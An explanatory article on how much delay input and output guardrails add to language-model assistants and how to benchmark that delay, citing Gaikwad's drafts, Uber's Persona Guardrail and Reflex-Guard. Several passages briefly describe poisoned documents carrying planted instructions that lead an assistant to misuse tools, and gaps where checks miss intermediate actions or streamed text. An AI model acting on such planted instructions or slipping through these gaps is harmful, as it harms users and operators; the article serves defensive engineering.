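# Latency overhead of input and output guardrails in language-model serving

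## How a guarded assistant answers a question

A guardrail is a check outside a language model's own training that can block, alter or flag the text going into the model or the text coming out. Companies that run chatbots and assistants use guardrails to stop harmful requests, keep poisoned documents away from the model and catch bad answers before anyone reads them. A guardrail's latency overhead is the extra time a request takes because the guardrail is on, all else equal. It can be too small to notice (a search for forbidden phrases) or last many seconds (a check that calls a large model several times). The user's wait depends on where the check runs as well as how long it takes. A 40 ms check adds 40 ms in one place but can keep the screen blank for seven seconds in another.

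### The path of one question

Suppose a company has an assistant that answers from its staff handbook, and an employee asks how much parental leave she can take. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. Her question first goes through an input check. If it passes, a small model converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search finds the handbook passages with the closest embeddings. A re-ranker, usually a slower and more accurate model, re-scores those passages, and the software adds the highest-scoring ones to the prompt with the question. The language model reads the whole prompt and writes an answer, which goes through an output check before she sees it.

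Gaikwad (2026), in *Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems*, puts times on the middle of this path. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and it has no official standing. Its timeline for a RAG assistant, with no guardrail in it, runs like this:

| Stage | Time taken | Clock at the end |
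|---|---|---|
| Embedding the question | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| Searching the documents | 45 ms | 60 ms |
| Re-ranking the results | 120 ms | 180 ms |
| Inserting them into the prompt | 5 ms | 185 ms |
| Generating up to the first token | 200 ms | 385 ms |

These numbers, including the 120 ms for the re-ranker, are examples rather than measurements, but they show roughly where the time goes. Nearly half of the 385 ms passes before the language model starts on the prompt, and a defence that filters or rewrites the fetched documents would lengthen that part. The 5 ms for insertion covers only pasting the passages into the prompt. The time the model takes to process them is counted in the last row.

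A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole input. It can process the input tokens in parallel, so computing power limits this phase, and the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. If the system has kept its earlier work on an identical opening, such as a standing set of instructions, it can skip that part. In the second phase, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. The hardware has to read the model's full weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed limits decode. A request may also have to queue before prefill begins, and on a busy system the wait can be longer than prefill itself.

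A companion draft, Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, defines the numbers that engineers use for all this. Time to first token (TTFT) runs from the request to the first piece of the answer. End-to-end latency runs from the request to the last piece. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between pieces once the answer has begun:

TPOT = (end-to-end latency − TTFT) / (number of output tokens − 1)

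A TPOT of 50 ms means 20 tokens a second, or about 900 English words a minute, which is several times faster than most people read. If the employee's answer is 150 tokens long, she waits about four tenths of a second for the first token, and the remaining 149 arrive over the next 149 × 50 = 7,450 ms. Her answer finishes 7,835 ms after she asked. These are example figures, and they ignore the network.

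TTFT also depends on where it is measured. In the timeline above, the employee's TTFT is 385 ms, but the TTFT at the model is 200 ms because it counts only queueing and prefill. An input check could take two seconds without changing the TTFT at the model, so an operator who quotes that figure will report that an input guardrail adds no latency.

Latency also varies from one request to the next, so engineers report percentiles. Half of all requests finish within the P50, or median, 95 per cent within the P95 and 99 per cent within the P99. The slowest few per cent make up the tail. An average can hide how slow the tail is, as one of the filters measured in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) shows. The filter turns a prompt into an embedding and passes that to a simple statistical classifier. These two components take 38 ms on their own. The whole pipeline has a median of 41 ms, a mean of 53 ms and a P99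 of 326 ms, so one request in a hundred takes at least 326 ms, about eight times the median. Over a conversation of eight turns, the chance of at least one such wait is about 8 per cent if slow requests occur independently. Tail figures also need a lot of data, and Gaikwad asks for at least 1,000 samples before anyone reports a P99.

### What the check itself has to do

The fastest guardrails check text against forbidden strings and regular expressions, or apply fixed rules about which actions an assistant may take. They add almost no latency, but they are brittle. They miss attacks phrased in new ways, and a crude rule about violent words will block someone who asks how to kill a process in Linux.

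Small classifiers come next. These models read a text once and return a score. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports 8 to 15 ms per input for its own classifiers on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. It gives more than 57 ms on the same type of processor for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, full language models trained to judge whether text is safe, but it takes those figures from another paper. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) attributes the gap to the way many such models generate their label as text, running a model of 7 to 70 billion parameters for each token.

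Guardrails that call a general-purpose model several times, or ask it to reason at length, are much slower. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed guardrails for simulated robots, counting only the guardrail's own work. A purely rule-based system took 0.00 seconds per episode, guards that make one call to a fine-tuned model per check took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and one that reasons about every low-level action before the robot performs it took 22.81 seconds. An episode can contain many checks, so these times don't apply to a single chat message, but the guardrails would probably rank in the same order.

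Parameter count is at best a rough guide to speed. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes the checks around Uber's customer-facing assistants and reports tests of several language models as judges. A model with 30 billion parameters had a median latency of 95 ms, compared with 170 ms for one with 8 billion, partly because the larger model activates only about 3 billion parameters per token.

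A judge of this kind has its own prefill, which takes longer when the question or documents are longer, and its own decode, which takes longer when the verdict is longer. Each output token adds far more time than each input token. One of Gaikwad's worked examples supposes that a large model processes 32,000 input tokens in 500 ms. At 50 ms per output token, a verdict of only ten tokens takes just as long. Both figures are assumptions and the exact ratio means little, but on real hardware, too, a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" in one token spends almost all its time on prefill, while a guard that generates an explanation spends most of its time on decode.

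*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails (2026)* measured how much longer a guard takes when it reasons before giving a verdict. Its guard, ARBITER, writes a case for the prompt being safe and a case for it being unsafe, then weighs them and decides. On 500 test prompts and a single H100, it averaged 0.664 seconds per prompt, against 0.067 seconds for a baseline that gives its verdict without reasoning. The paper also cites work by Sreedhar and colleagues in which unrestricted reasoning added 171 per cent to the latency, and limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut that increase to 35 per cent.

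It is less clear whether the reasoning is worth the added time. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) had a reasoning guard redo its chain of reasoning five times for each input, and only 2.5 per cent of its verdicts on text changed. This suggests that this particular guard's verdict was already settled before it began to write, though harder cases or other guards may still need the extra steps. A guard that reads the label from the model's internal state, without writing anything, was about a hundred times faster on one commodity graphics card.

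### Where the check sits

Guardrails add time to the employee's request. In Gaikwad's example stack, a 2 ms pattern filter and a 12 ms classifier run before the model, and a 34 ms check of the answer's meaning and an 8 ms scan for personal data run after it. The four steps take 56 ms in total.

The 14 ms of input checks simply push everything back. Her first word arrives at 399 ms instead of 385 ms, and the words after it come at the same pace as before. (An input check at the front door reads only her question. If someone has planted hostile instructions in the handbook, a check has to come after the search to catch them, and then it has the passages to read as well.)

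The 42 ms of output checks have a different effect under full buffering, where the system holds back the entire answer until it passes the check. In the example, the model finishes writing before the check starts at 7,849 ms, and the employee sees nothing until the check ends at 7,891 ms. End-to-end latency rises by only 56 ms, less than one per cent, but the wait for the first visible word rises from 0.4 seconds to 7.9. TPOT measured at her screen falls to almost zero because the whole text arrives at once, so a benchmark that reported only TPOT would rank the guarded assistant as faster.

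In Gaikwad's example of buffered output inspection, the model's time to first token (TTFT) is 200 ms and the check takes 50 ms, so the user's TTFT is 250 ms plus network time. This total is right only if the check needs just the opening of the answer. If it needs the whole answer, the user must also wait for the decode phase to finish.

Streaming inspection checks the answer in pieces as the model writes it, so the user can start reading before the answer is finished. Each check can delay the text, though, and make it arrive unevenly, which engineers call jitter. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated these delays by replaying answers averaging 160 tokens in 16 sentence-sized chunks, with a guard that takes 36 ms per call. One check at the end added 36 ms to the total, while pausing the model for a check after every chunk added 576 ms. Whether anyone would notice the pauses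 depends on the model's speed. At 20 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes half a second to write, so a 36 ms pause is hard to notice, but at 320 tokens a second the pause lasts longer than the writing.

A system can also show text first and check it afterwards. Amazon's cloud service offers both arrangements, as AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains. By default, it holds each chunk of text until the scan is done. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks at once, scans them in the background and cuts off the rest of the answer if it finds a problem. This adds no delay to the text, but the user may already have read the problematic part. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call the interval before the cutoff an exposure window. In hybrid inspection, the system buffers the first part of the answer, then streams the rest with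 spot checks, and returns to full buffering if it finds a suspicious pattern.

### Wait, overlap or select

Practitioners disagree about whether to wait for a check to finish before doing anything else, run it while the model works, or use slow checks on only some requests.

Pal and colleagues argue that the system must validate a request before the assistant acts on it and a response before the customer gets it, so the checks cannot run asynchronously and must be made fast. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for its agent-building software, describes the opposite default for input checks, which start at the same time as the model. Their running time overlaps with the model's, but the model may have spent tokens or run tools by the time a check rejects the request. OpenAI recommends blocking where starting the main model is too costly or too risky. Part of the disagreement therefore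 depends on what the assistant can do, since a late rejection wastes some computation in the handbook assistant but may come after a transfer has been made if the assistant can move money.

Yu and colleagues have the model generate the next sentence of its output while the guard checks the previous one. In their simulation, the added time fell from 576 ms back to 36 ms at generation speeds of up to 160 tokens a second.

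The selective approach is a cascade, in which a fast check covers all traffic and passes only doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate one. *COGNIT-Guard* splits such a cascade between an ordinary processor and a specialised AI chip. In Gaikwad's example figures, a request that raises no flags clears inspection in 8 ms, and one that needs deeper analysis before the system allows it takes 45 ms. If flags are rare, the cascade hardly changes median latency but raises tail latency, delaying attackers and also harmless users whose questions looked odd.

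## Comparing response times with and without a guardrail

An operator can measure how much time a guardrail adds by running the same assistant with the guardrail on and with it off, then comparing the response times. Gaikwad defines guardrail processing overhead by this comparison.

Timing the guardrail alone can give a different result from comparing response times with it on and off. A check that takes 40 ms by itself may add nothing to the wait if it finishes while the model is still processing the prompt, and it may add more than 40 ms if it competes with the model for the same processor. The on/off comparison measures both effects. It also needs only one clock, because the tester's machine records when it sends each request and when it receives the answer. Subtracting a time on the guardrail's server from a time on the model's server includes any error between the two clocks. *Benchmarking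 Methodology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) allows up to 10 ms of such error, which is about as long as a small classifier takes.

Gaikwad also requires testers to declare the boundary of the system they are timing. The narrowest boundary, the model engine, covers only the software that runs the model. The application gateway adds authentication, rate limits and the filters on inputs and outputs. The compound system adds document retrieval, tools and any multi-step reasoning. Testers must also state whether they measured the times at the user's end, at the edge of the network or inside the serving system. A time measured at the engine boundary leaves out an input filter, as the TTFT at the model does. The time for a check on the passages from the staff handbook may be counted only at the compound boundary.

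These rules are one independent researcher's proposals and have not been adopted as a standard, so testers don't have to follow them, even those worded with "must". Most of the advice is sensible, though.

Gaikwad turns the definition into a test with four configurations: no guardrails, input filters only, output filters only, and everything on. The tester runs harmless conversations through each one at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of capacity and subtracts the unguarded figures from the guarded ones. He illustrates the report with invented numbers:

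| Guardrails on | TTFT, P50 | TTFT, P99 | End-to-end, P50 | End-to-end, P99 | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 ms | 234 ms | 4.2 s | 8.7 s | 2,867 |
| Input filter | 112 ms | 267 ms | 4.3 s | 8.9 s | 2,756 |
| Output filter | 101 ms | 242 ms | 4.8 s | 9.8 s | 2,412 |
| All | 118 ms | 289 ms | 5.0 s | 10.2 s | 2,289 |

The last column shows how specifying a load of "75 per cent of capacity" can mislead. Three quarters of the unguarded system's capacity is 2,150 tokens a second, which is 94 per cent of the guarded system's capacity. If the tester loads each system to 75 per cent of its own capacity, the guarded one gets a fifth less work and looks faster than it would in use. Employees will ask the same number of questions with or without a guardrail, so both runs should use the same request rate.

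A company can't always measure response times without any guardrail. If it uses a model through a provider's API, it may be unable to turn off the provider's filters. It can then measure only the latency its own guardrails add.

### Making the two runs alike

The comparison isolates the guardrail only if nothing else changes, and small differences elsewhere can easily outweigh a 50 ms check.

The runs with and without the guardrail need the same prompts. Gaikwad asks for the same requests in the same order, with the random seeds fixed and reported. Naming a public dataset doesn't ensure that the prompts match. Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, gave one dataset to two benchmarking tools and found a 50 per cent discrepancy in the number of input tokens processed, because tools differ in how they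 shorten, sample and order prompts. A tester should therefore log the token counts as well as the name of the dataset.

The answers need to be the same length in both runs. At 50 ms per output token, an answer ten tokens longer takes another half-second, ten times the delay from a 50 ms guard. Models usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths. The tester can force every answer to a fixed length or replay recorded answers. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely token, makes the lengths more repeatable, but the setting has to match in both runs because it can affect speed. On identical hardware with 1,000 requests, Chandrasekar and Kramberger measured 6,767 tokens a second at a temperature of zero and 5,573 at 0.7.

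Fixed output lengths suit a guardrail that only passes or blocks text. If a guardrail rewrites the prompt and the model then generates a longer response, the time spent generating the extra tokens is part of the guardrail's latency overhead. To measure it, the tester has to let the output length vary.

Some testers may prefer to divide end-to-end latency by the number of output tokens. Chandrasekar and Kramberger propose this measure because it includes queueing and prefill, which TPOT leaves out. Gaikwad warns against reporting it alone, since users experience the wait for the first word and the pace of the rest separately. He is right about guardrails. In the handbook example with full buffering, they raise latency per token only from 52.2 to 52.6 ms, although the employee waits more than seven seconds longer for the first visible word.

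Shared servers speed up and slow down with other customers' traffic. If all the unguarded requests ran in a quiet morning and all the guarded ones in a busy afternoon, the difference in response times would include the effect of the afternoon's traffic. A paired design reduces this problem by sending each prompt twice, once with the guard and once without, in random order. The tests of ADTGuard, a guard that runs while the model is answering, used paired runs.

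Random order also reduces bias from caching, which lets a repeated prompt skip much of its prefill. In Gaikwad's example figures, the median TTFT is 312 ms with this cache off and 98 ms with it warm. That 214 ms difference is much larger than the latency of a 14 ms input filter. His guardrail test runs the unguarded configuration first and then repeats the workload with guardrails on, so a tester who follows it without clearing the cache could measure lower latency with guardrails than without them. Randomising the order spreads the cache's advantage over both configurations, although it adds noise. A cleaner method is to keep the system prompt cached for both runs, as it would be in daily use, and clear everything else before each run. Chandrasekar and Kramberger want every benchmark to report how often the cache supplied part of a prompt.

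Servers are also slow just after they start, while they compile code and allocate memory. Gaikwad excludes this warm-up from the results. He asks for at least 100 requests or 10,000 output tokens, whichever is greater, before measurement begins, and suggests checking that the latency of a test request has settled to within 10 per cent. The guard needs warming up too, since it may have to load a model or compile its rules. If a tester switches it on halfway through the session, the response times measured with the guard will include its warm-up.

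### Load generators that wait for replies

The timing of the requests matters as much as their content. A load generator is a program that simulates users by sending requests. The easiest kind to write uses a closed loop, which sends a request, waits for the reply, records the time and then sends the next request. An open loop sends requests on a schedule, whether or not earlier replies have come back.

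A closed-loop test hides delay because each client waits for a reply before sending its next request, so it sends fewer requests while the system is slow. Friedrich, Wingerath and Ritter, in *Coordinated Omission in NoSQL Database Benchmarking*, describe a client that aims for ten operations a second and a database that freezes for one second. Suppose the test lasts 20 seconds and every other reply is almost instant. The client sends one request, waits out the freeze, records a one-second delay and then catches up. Only one of its 200 readings is slow, so the measured P99 is close to zero. But ten requests were due during the freeze, and if real users had sent them on schedule, they would have waited 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 seconds and so on down to 0.1. The true P99 is 0.8 seconds. The engineer Gil Tene coined the name "coordinated omission" for this problem around 2012, according to the blog post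 *ycsb is obsolete*.

A closed-loop test can greatly understate tail latency even when the server stalls only briefly. Brooker (2023), in *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse*, simulated a server that takes 0.1 ms for 99.9 per cent of requests and 10 ms for the rest, and is busy 80 per cent of the time. The P99 was below 1 ms with a single client in a closed loop, but over 25 ms in an open loop, where requests kept arriving during each slow one and formed a queue. Brooker simulated a generic server rather than a language model and calls the example a little extreme, but guardrails with occasional slow calls have a similar latency distribution.

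A closed loop also skews a comparison between two configurations, because the slower one receives less traffic. Suppose 100 simulated users each send a new request as soon as the last reply arrives. If replies take 2 seconds, the system receives 50 requests a second. A guard that adds half a second cuts that to 40, so the results don't include any queueing the guard would have caused at 50 requests a second.

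*LLMRunner* (2026) defends closed loops because people do wait for an answer before they ask again. Its simulated users pause after each reply for about as long as a person might take to read it and type the next question. These pauses remove most of the effect that slower replies have on traffic. If each of the 100 users spends 58 seconds reading and typing, adding half a second to a 2-second reply reduces traffic by less than one per cent. A closed loop with realistic pauses is a fair model for a small, known group of users, such as one company's staff. An open loop is more realistic for a public service, where new people arrive regardless of how long others are waiting. Gaikwad requires load generators to support both, and in open-loop mode a slow response must not delay the next request.

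It isn't always obvious whether a benchmarking tool uses an open or closed loop. Brooker (2025) observes that most cloud systems are open while most benchmarks are closed, though his benchmark examples come from databases. *LLMRunner* describes open loops as the most common design among language-model benchmarks. But Chandrasekar and Kramberger report that many modern tools have replaced target request rates with a cap on simultaneous requests, which in effect closes the loop.

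A slow load generator can also miss the target request rate and inflate the recorded latency. Chandrasekar and Kramberger tested several tools against a simulated server that returns tokens with no computing delay, so nearly all the recorded latency came from the tools. With a target of 1,000 requests a second on a machine with 144 virtual processors, two single-process tools reached only 146 and 443. Single-process tools added between 8 ms and 58 seconds to the recorded latency, while the researchers' own tool, which splits the work over many processes, added 0.63 ms.

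Subtracting one run from the other cancels only part of the error caused by the testing tool's own delay. That delay depends on how many tokens reach the tool at once, and a guard that buffers answers and releases them whole changes that number. Two simple precautions are to compare the achieved request rate with the requested rate and to run the tool against a dummy server first.

### Percentiles can miss a delay

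Subtracting the P99 response time without the guardrail from the P99 with it, as Gaikwad's test does, can badly understate how much the guardrail delayed individual requests, even when both sets of response times are clean.

Suppose that of 100 requests, 90 take 1 second without a guard and 10 take 4 seconds. The guard adds 0.05 seconds to 95 of them and 2 seconds to five of the fast ones, perhaps because their wording triggered a slower check. Those five now take 3 seconds. The ten slow requests take 4.05 seconds and are still the slowest.

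| | Guard off | Guard on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | 1 s | 1.05 s | 0.05 s |
| P90 | 1 s | 3 s | 2 s |
| P99 | 4 s | 4.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Mean | 1.30 s | 1.45 s | 0.15 s |

The P99 response times with and without the guardrail differ by 0.05 seconds. Subtracting each request's unguarded time from its guarded time before taking any percentile gives 95 differences of 0.05 seconds and five of 2 seconds, so the P99 of the paired differences is 2 seconds, forty times as much. Comparing the P99s misses the five delayed requests because, even with the delay, they are not among the slowest one per cent. Comparing the P90s does detect them, but only because of where their response times happen to fall in the distribution.

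An operator who has promised that 99 per cent of replies will arrive within 5 seconds needs the P99 of the guarded system, which this guard barely changes. The paired differences show how much longer the guard can make a person wait. The mean overhead is the same either way, since the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

Percentile overheads also can't be added across checks. Suppose 100 requests each take 1 second, one check adds a second to one request, and another check adds a second to a different request. With either check alone, 99 requests still finish in 1 second, so the P99 doesn't change. With both on, two requests take 2 seconds and the P99 rises by a second. Gaikwad advises testers to add up the component overheads and, if the total doesn't match the full system's overhead, to conclude that the components interact. That inference is sound for means,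 but in this example the P99 overheads don't add up even though the checks don't interact.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. If the 100 requests are a random sample and the two runs differ only in the guard, the usual way to find the uncertainty is a bootstrap. The tester draws 100 pairs at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it, and calculates their mean difference. The tester repeats this several thousand times and keeps the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. In this example, the range runs from about 0.07 to 0.25 seconds. If the tester ignores the pairing and resamples the two runs separately, the range is roughly −0.11 to 0.41 seconds, so the guard might add nothing. Without pairing, the tester would need nearly ten times as many requests to reach the same precision.

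Under realistic traffic, one slow request can delay those behind it, so the requests in a run aren't independent. The tester should therefore replay the same arrival schedule with the guard on and off, match each request across the two runs, and bootstrap by resampling whole pairs of runs instead of single requests. Gaikwad asks for confidence intervals and at least three independent runs, but three pairs are too few for this bootstrap because they can form only ten different resamples. Twenty short runs would be more useful than three long ones, provided each is long enough for queues to build up and clear.

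### Blocked requests make a guard look fast

A guard that refuses a request saves the time the model would have spent answering it. If the tester averages over all requests, this saving can offset the delay the guard adds to the other requests.

Suppose every request takes 2 seconds without a guard. The guard takes 0.05 seconds and blocks 5 per cent of requests at once. Out of 100 requests, 95 now take 2.05 seconds and five end after 0.05 seconds, so the mean is

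(95 × 2.05 + 5 × 0.05) / 100 = 1.95 seconds.

The mean has fallen by 0.05 seconds, although every user who got an answer waited 0.05 seconds longer. If the guard takes *g* seconds, the model takes *T* seconds and the guard blocks a fraction *b* of requests, the mean changes by *g* − *bT*. It falls whenever *b* is greater than *g*/*T*, which is 2.5 per cent here. This threshold is lower for slower models. The handbook assistant takes about 7.8 seconds to answer and its input checks take 14 ms, so blocking one question in every 560 would cancel out the checks' delay in the mean. An output check that cuts an answer short has a similar effect on end-to-end latency.

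Gaikwad separates passing latency, the overhead when a request goes through, from blocking latency, the time the guard takes to decide to refuse a request. He also asks for the latency distribution for each type of decision. In his example figures, a block takes 3 ms if the request matches a known pattern and 67 ms if the guard has to analyse its meaning. He adds that blocking speed is meaningless by itself, since a firewall that blocked every request in 1 ms would be useless.

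Dropping the blocked requests from only the guarded run leaves a bias, because the unguarded run still includes them. In the earlier example, 90 requests take 1 second and 10 take 4. If a guard adds 0.05 seconds and blocks all ten slow requests, the answered requests average 1.05 seconds, compared with 1.30 for the full unguarded run, so the guard appears to save 0.25 seconds. The proper baseline is the same 90 requests without the guard, which average 1 second. A paired design provides that baseline automatically.

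Gaikwad recommends measuring overhead with only harmless prompts. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because guards also block some harmless prompts. *Reflex-Guard* reports a false positive rate of 5.4 per cent for its logistic regression classifier at the default setting, slightly more than the share of prompts blocked in the worked example.

### How many requests a percentile needs

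Gaikwad asks for at least 100 requests for a P50, 1,000 for a P99 and 10,000 for a P99.9. If the tester reports passed and blocked requests separately, each group needs its own sample. With 5 per cent of requests blocked, the tester must send 20,000 requests to get the 1,000 blocked ones needed for a P99.

The minimum of 1,000 requests gives only a rough estimate of the P99. On average, ten of those requests are slower than the true P99, but by chance the number can easily be anywhere from 4 to 17. Gaikwad states that 1,000 samples put the P99 within 10 per cent of its true value at 95 per cent confidence, but the margin depends on the shape of the tail. For an exponential distribution, a common textbook model of response times, it is about 13 per cent, and heavier tails make it wider.

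With 100 requests, the measured P99 is the second-slowest reading. If the requests are independent, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them is slower than the true P99. A bootstrap can't correct for this, because it only resamples the existing readings. A tester needs 299 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one slower than the true P99.

*Reflex-Guard* (August 2026) reports latency for 100 prompts, run one at a time with 10 warm-up passes on a Tesla T4, a modest graphics processor, through Google's Colab service. With logistic regression, one of seven classifiers tested on the guard's embeddings, the separate components add up to 37.97 ms, of which the embedding takes 35.27 ms. The end-to-end times are longer, with a median of 40.85 ms, a mean of 53.17 ms and a P99 of 325.80 ms, and also include data conversion and system overhead.

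The median is 8 per cent above the sum of the component times, and the mean is 40 per cent above it. The sum is therefore a fair estimate for a typical request, but it underestimates the mean. A few outliers could explain the gap between the median and the mean, since four or five requests at around 326 ms would be enough to produce it.

The paper also gives a second set of mean latencies, in a table that scores each classifier on speed and accuracy together:

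| Classifier | Median | Mean | Mean in the scoring table | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40.85 ms | 53.17 ms | 48.92 ms | 325.80 ms |
| LightGBM | 41.71 ms | 54.88 ms | 65.24 ms | 284.73 ms |
| HistGradientBoosting | 53.34 ms | 69.81 ms | 52.87 ms | 463.53 ms |
| XGBoost | 65.60 ms | 85.90 ms | 56.85 ms | 540.61 ms |
| K-nearest neighbours | 71.81 ms | 88.67 ms | 71.45 ms | 491.72 ms |
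| AdaBoost | 99.52 ms | 116.93 ms | 113.28 ms | 355.44 ms |
| Random forest | 181.53 ms | 193.97 ms | 179.67 ms | 422.88 ms |

The P99s follow no sensible order. Random forest has by far the slowest median, yet its P99 is lower than XGBoost's. This suggests that the P99s mostly reflect brief slowdowns on a shared machine, and they can't be used to rank the classifiers. The means aren't stable either. XGBoost's two means differ by 29 ms, and LightGBM is faster than HistGradientBoosting in one column and slower in the other. The paper recommends HistGradientBoosting over LightGBM based partly on the scoring table, so the other set of means might have led to a different recommendation. Repeated runs and confidence intervals would have shown whether the differences were real.

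The abstract gives 95.9 per cent recall (the share of harmful prompts caught) at 37.6 ms "end-to-end latency". The recall is from HistGradientBoosting, but the latency is from LightGBM and is the sum of the component times rather than an end-to-end time.

The tests had no language model behind the guard, so these figures measure the guard's own latency rather than the difference in latency with the guard on and off. The guard's time alone is a reasonable estimate of what it adds to the time to first token if it runs on its own hardware and finishes before the model starts. The tests also handled one prompt at a time, so no queue could form.

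The comparison with rival systems is weaker still, because *Reflex-Guard* takes their response times from earlier work and the researchers didn't rerun either system on their own hardware. The paper cites 255 ms for Llama Guard 2 and 723 ms for SafeDecoding, a method that steers the model's word choice during generation. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* reports just over 57 ms for Llama Guard 3, the successor to Llama Guard 2, on the much faster H100. That is close to Reflex-Guard's mean of 53 ms on a T4, so much of the apparent fivefold advantage over Llama Guard 2 could be due to the difference in processors.

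## Checks that must finish before the answer proceeds

A blocking check delays the next stage until it returns a verdict. With one before the assistant and another after it, an operator can promise that the assistant never starts work on an unchecked request and that nobody reads unchecked output. The operator can't promise either with checks that run in the background. When a blocking input check refuses a request, it also saves all the compute the main model would have used.

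The drawback is that the delays add up, because no part of a check overlaps with the assistant's own work:

end-to-end latency = input check + assistant's time + output check

A faster guardrail can't shorten the middle term, which covers retrieval, tool use and generation. Supporters of blocking checks therefore focus on making the two outer terms short and predictable.

### Uber's reasons for waiting

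Persona Guardrail (Pal et al., October 2026) is a blocking design in daily use at Uber. Each assistant has a list of things that customers may ask it to do. The guard compares every request with that list before the assistant starts, and every response with a similar list before the customer gets it. Uber can set the guard to reject attacks and also harmless requests outside the assistant's job, such as a medical question to a ride-booking assistant.

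The argument against asynchronous checking is that a verdict must come before the assistant acts or the customer reads the answer. This is convincing for a request that triggers an action, but weaker for one that only produces text, because a system could let the model start writing and discard the draft if the verdict is negative. Uber does run checks in the background when it tries out a new policy, applying the new version to a sample of live traffic in "shadow mode", where its verdicts affect nobody.

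Input and output checks can miss problems that arise between them. Pal and colleagues assume that the attacker is the customer and that the documents and tools are trustworthy, and their guards don't inspect the assistant's intermediate actions. A harmless question could pass the input check, and a poisoned document could then lead the assistant to misuse a tool. The output check would cover only the final response. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a similar gap in OpenAI's own software, where input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. It advises developers to put a check next to any tool that has side effects. Each of these checks adds to the total delay, so ten tool calls with a 25 ms check on each would add a quarter of a second.

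A blocking guard that fails can also make the assistant unavailable, because no request can proceed without the guard's result. Uber runs several guard servers in each region and sends requests only to healthy ones, so a single failure reduces capacity without stopping the service.

### A budget set as a fraction

Pal and colleagues judge the guard's delay against a "transparency budget", a small, fixed fraction of the application's end-to-end processing time, set so that users don't notice the guard. They don't disclose the fraction, but they derive from it a target 90th-percentile latency of under 100 ms for each call to the guard model.

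A 100 ms target is a smaller share of a slow assistant's response time. It is 1.3 per cent of the 7.8 seconds the handbook assistant takes to finish its answer, but would be 10 per cent of a one-second reply. Each turn also needs two calls, so if exactly 90 per cent of calls met the target and slow calls occurred independently, 19 per cent of turns would include at least one call over 100 ms.

Models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs couldn't consistently meet the latency target because of network and serving delays, so Uber runs an open-weight model on its own servers. Comparing each request's embedding with stored examples was the fastest method Uber considered, but it needed a separate, constantly updated set of examples for every assistant and handled unfamiliar requests poorly. A fine-tuned classifier did worse on assistants missing from its training data. Uber chose a general language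 model, which takes longer to run but needs only a different list in its prompt for each assistant.

### Making a language model answer in time

The guard outputs one token, allow or block, so nearly all its latency comes from prefill. Credit checks and data labelling can follow the same pattern, and *PrefillOnly* (2025) describes an engine built for it. Because every output has the same length, the engine can calculate how long each request will take before it starts, and can run the shortest first. It handled up to four times as many requests per second as existing engines without raising the average or P99 latency. Uber uses vLLM, a general-purpose engine, but the time its guard takes per request is just as predictable.

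Prefill is short because most of each prompt is the same every time. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache. These results depend only on the token and the ones before it, so when two prompts open with identical text, the server can reuse the results for that opening and start reading where the prompts differ. Because the match has to be unbroken from the first token, a guard's prompt should begin with the fixed instructions and end with the customer's message. Putting the current time at the top would lose nearly all the benefit. In Uber's traffic, the fixed part makes up about 93 per cent of the input tokens.

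Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *PrefixBench-H100*, measured how much time this kind of reuse saves. They ran Qwen2-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, on one Nvidia H100 NVL and sent it one request at a time. With vLLM, the median TTFT was:

| Length of the shared opening | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 ms | 25 ms |
| 2,048 tokens | 92 ms | 37 ms |
| 8,192 tokens | 345 ms | 53 ms |

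With the longest opening, about 92 per cent of the input came from the cache, close to Uber's share, and the TTFT fell by 85 per cent. Uber probably saves fewer milliseconds per call, because about 86 per cent of its guard prompts are shorter than 1,000 tokens. At the rate in the table, the 7B model takes about 33 ms to process 1,000 tokens, and Uber's model does less computation per token. Even so, saving 20 or 30 ms is useful when the budget is 100 ms.

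The saving depends on the server already having the start of the prompt in its cache. Each assistant has its own list of permitted requests, so its prompts share only part of their opening text with other assistants' prompts. Uber's router takes each server's cache contents into account when choosing where to send a request.

Reusing the cache also makes a detailed policy practical, because the guard does not have to process the policy again on every call. Pal and colleagues tested the guard on 2,000 labelled messages. It judged 85.7 per cent correctly with only a general description of the assistant, and 95.9 per cent with a refined list of permitted requests and responses.

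A cap on prompt length limits how long the slowest calls take. The system rejects any prompt over 4,096 tokens before it reaches the graphics processor, which affected 2.1 per cent of a sample of 23,738 production prompts. This keeps long prompts from slowing other requests, but Pal and colleagues don't explain what a customer sees when a prompt is rejected. They report that the guard wrongly blocks fewer than 1 per cent of legitimate interactions in production. That figure probably excludes overlong prompts, because they alone would push the rate above 1 per cent if more than about half of them were legitimate.

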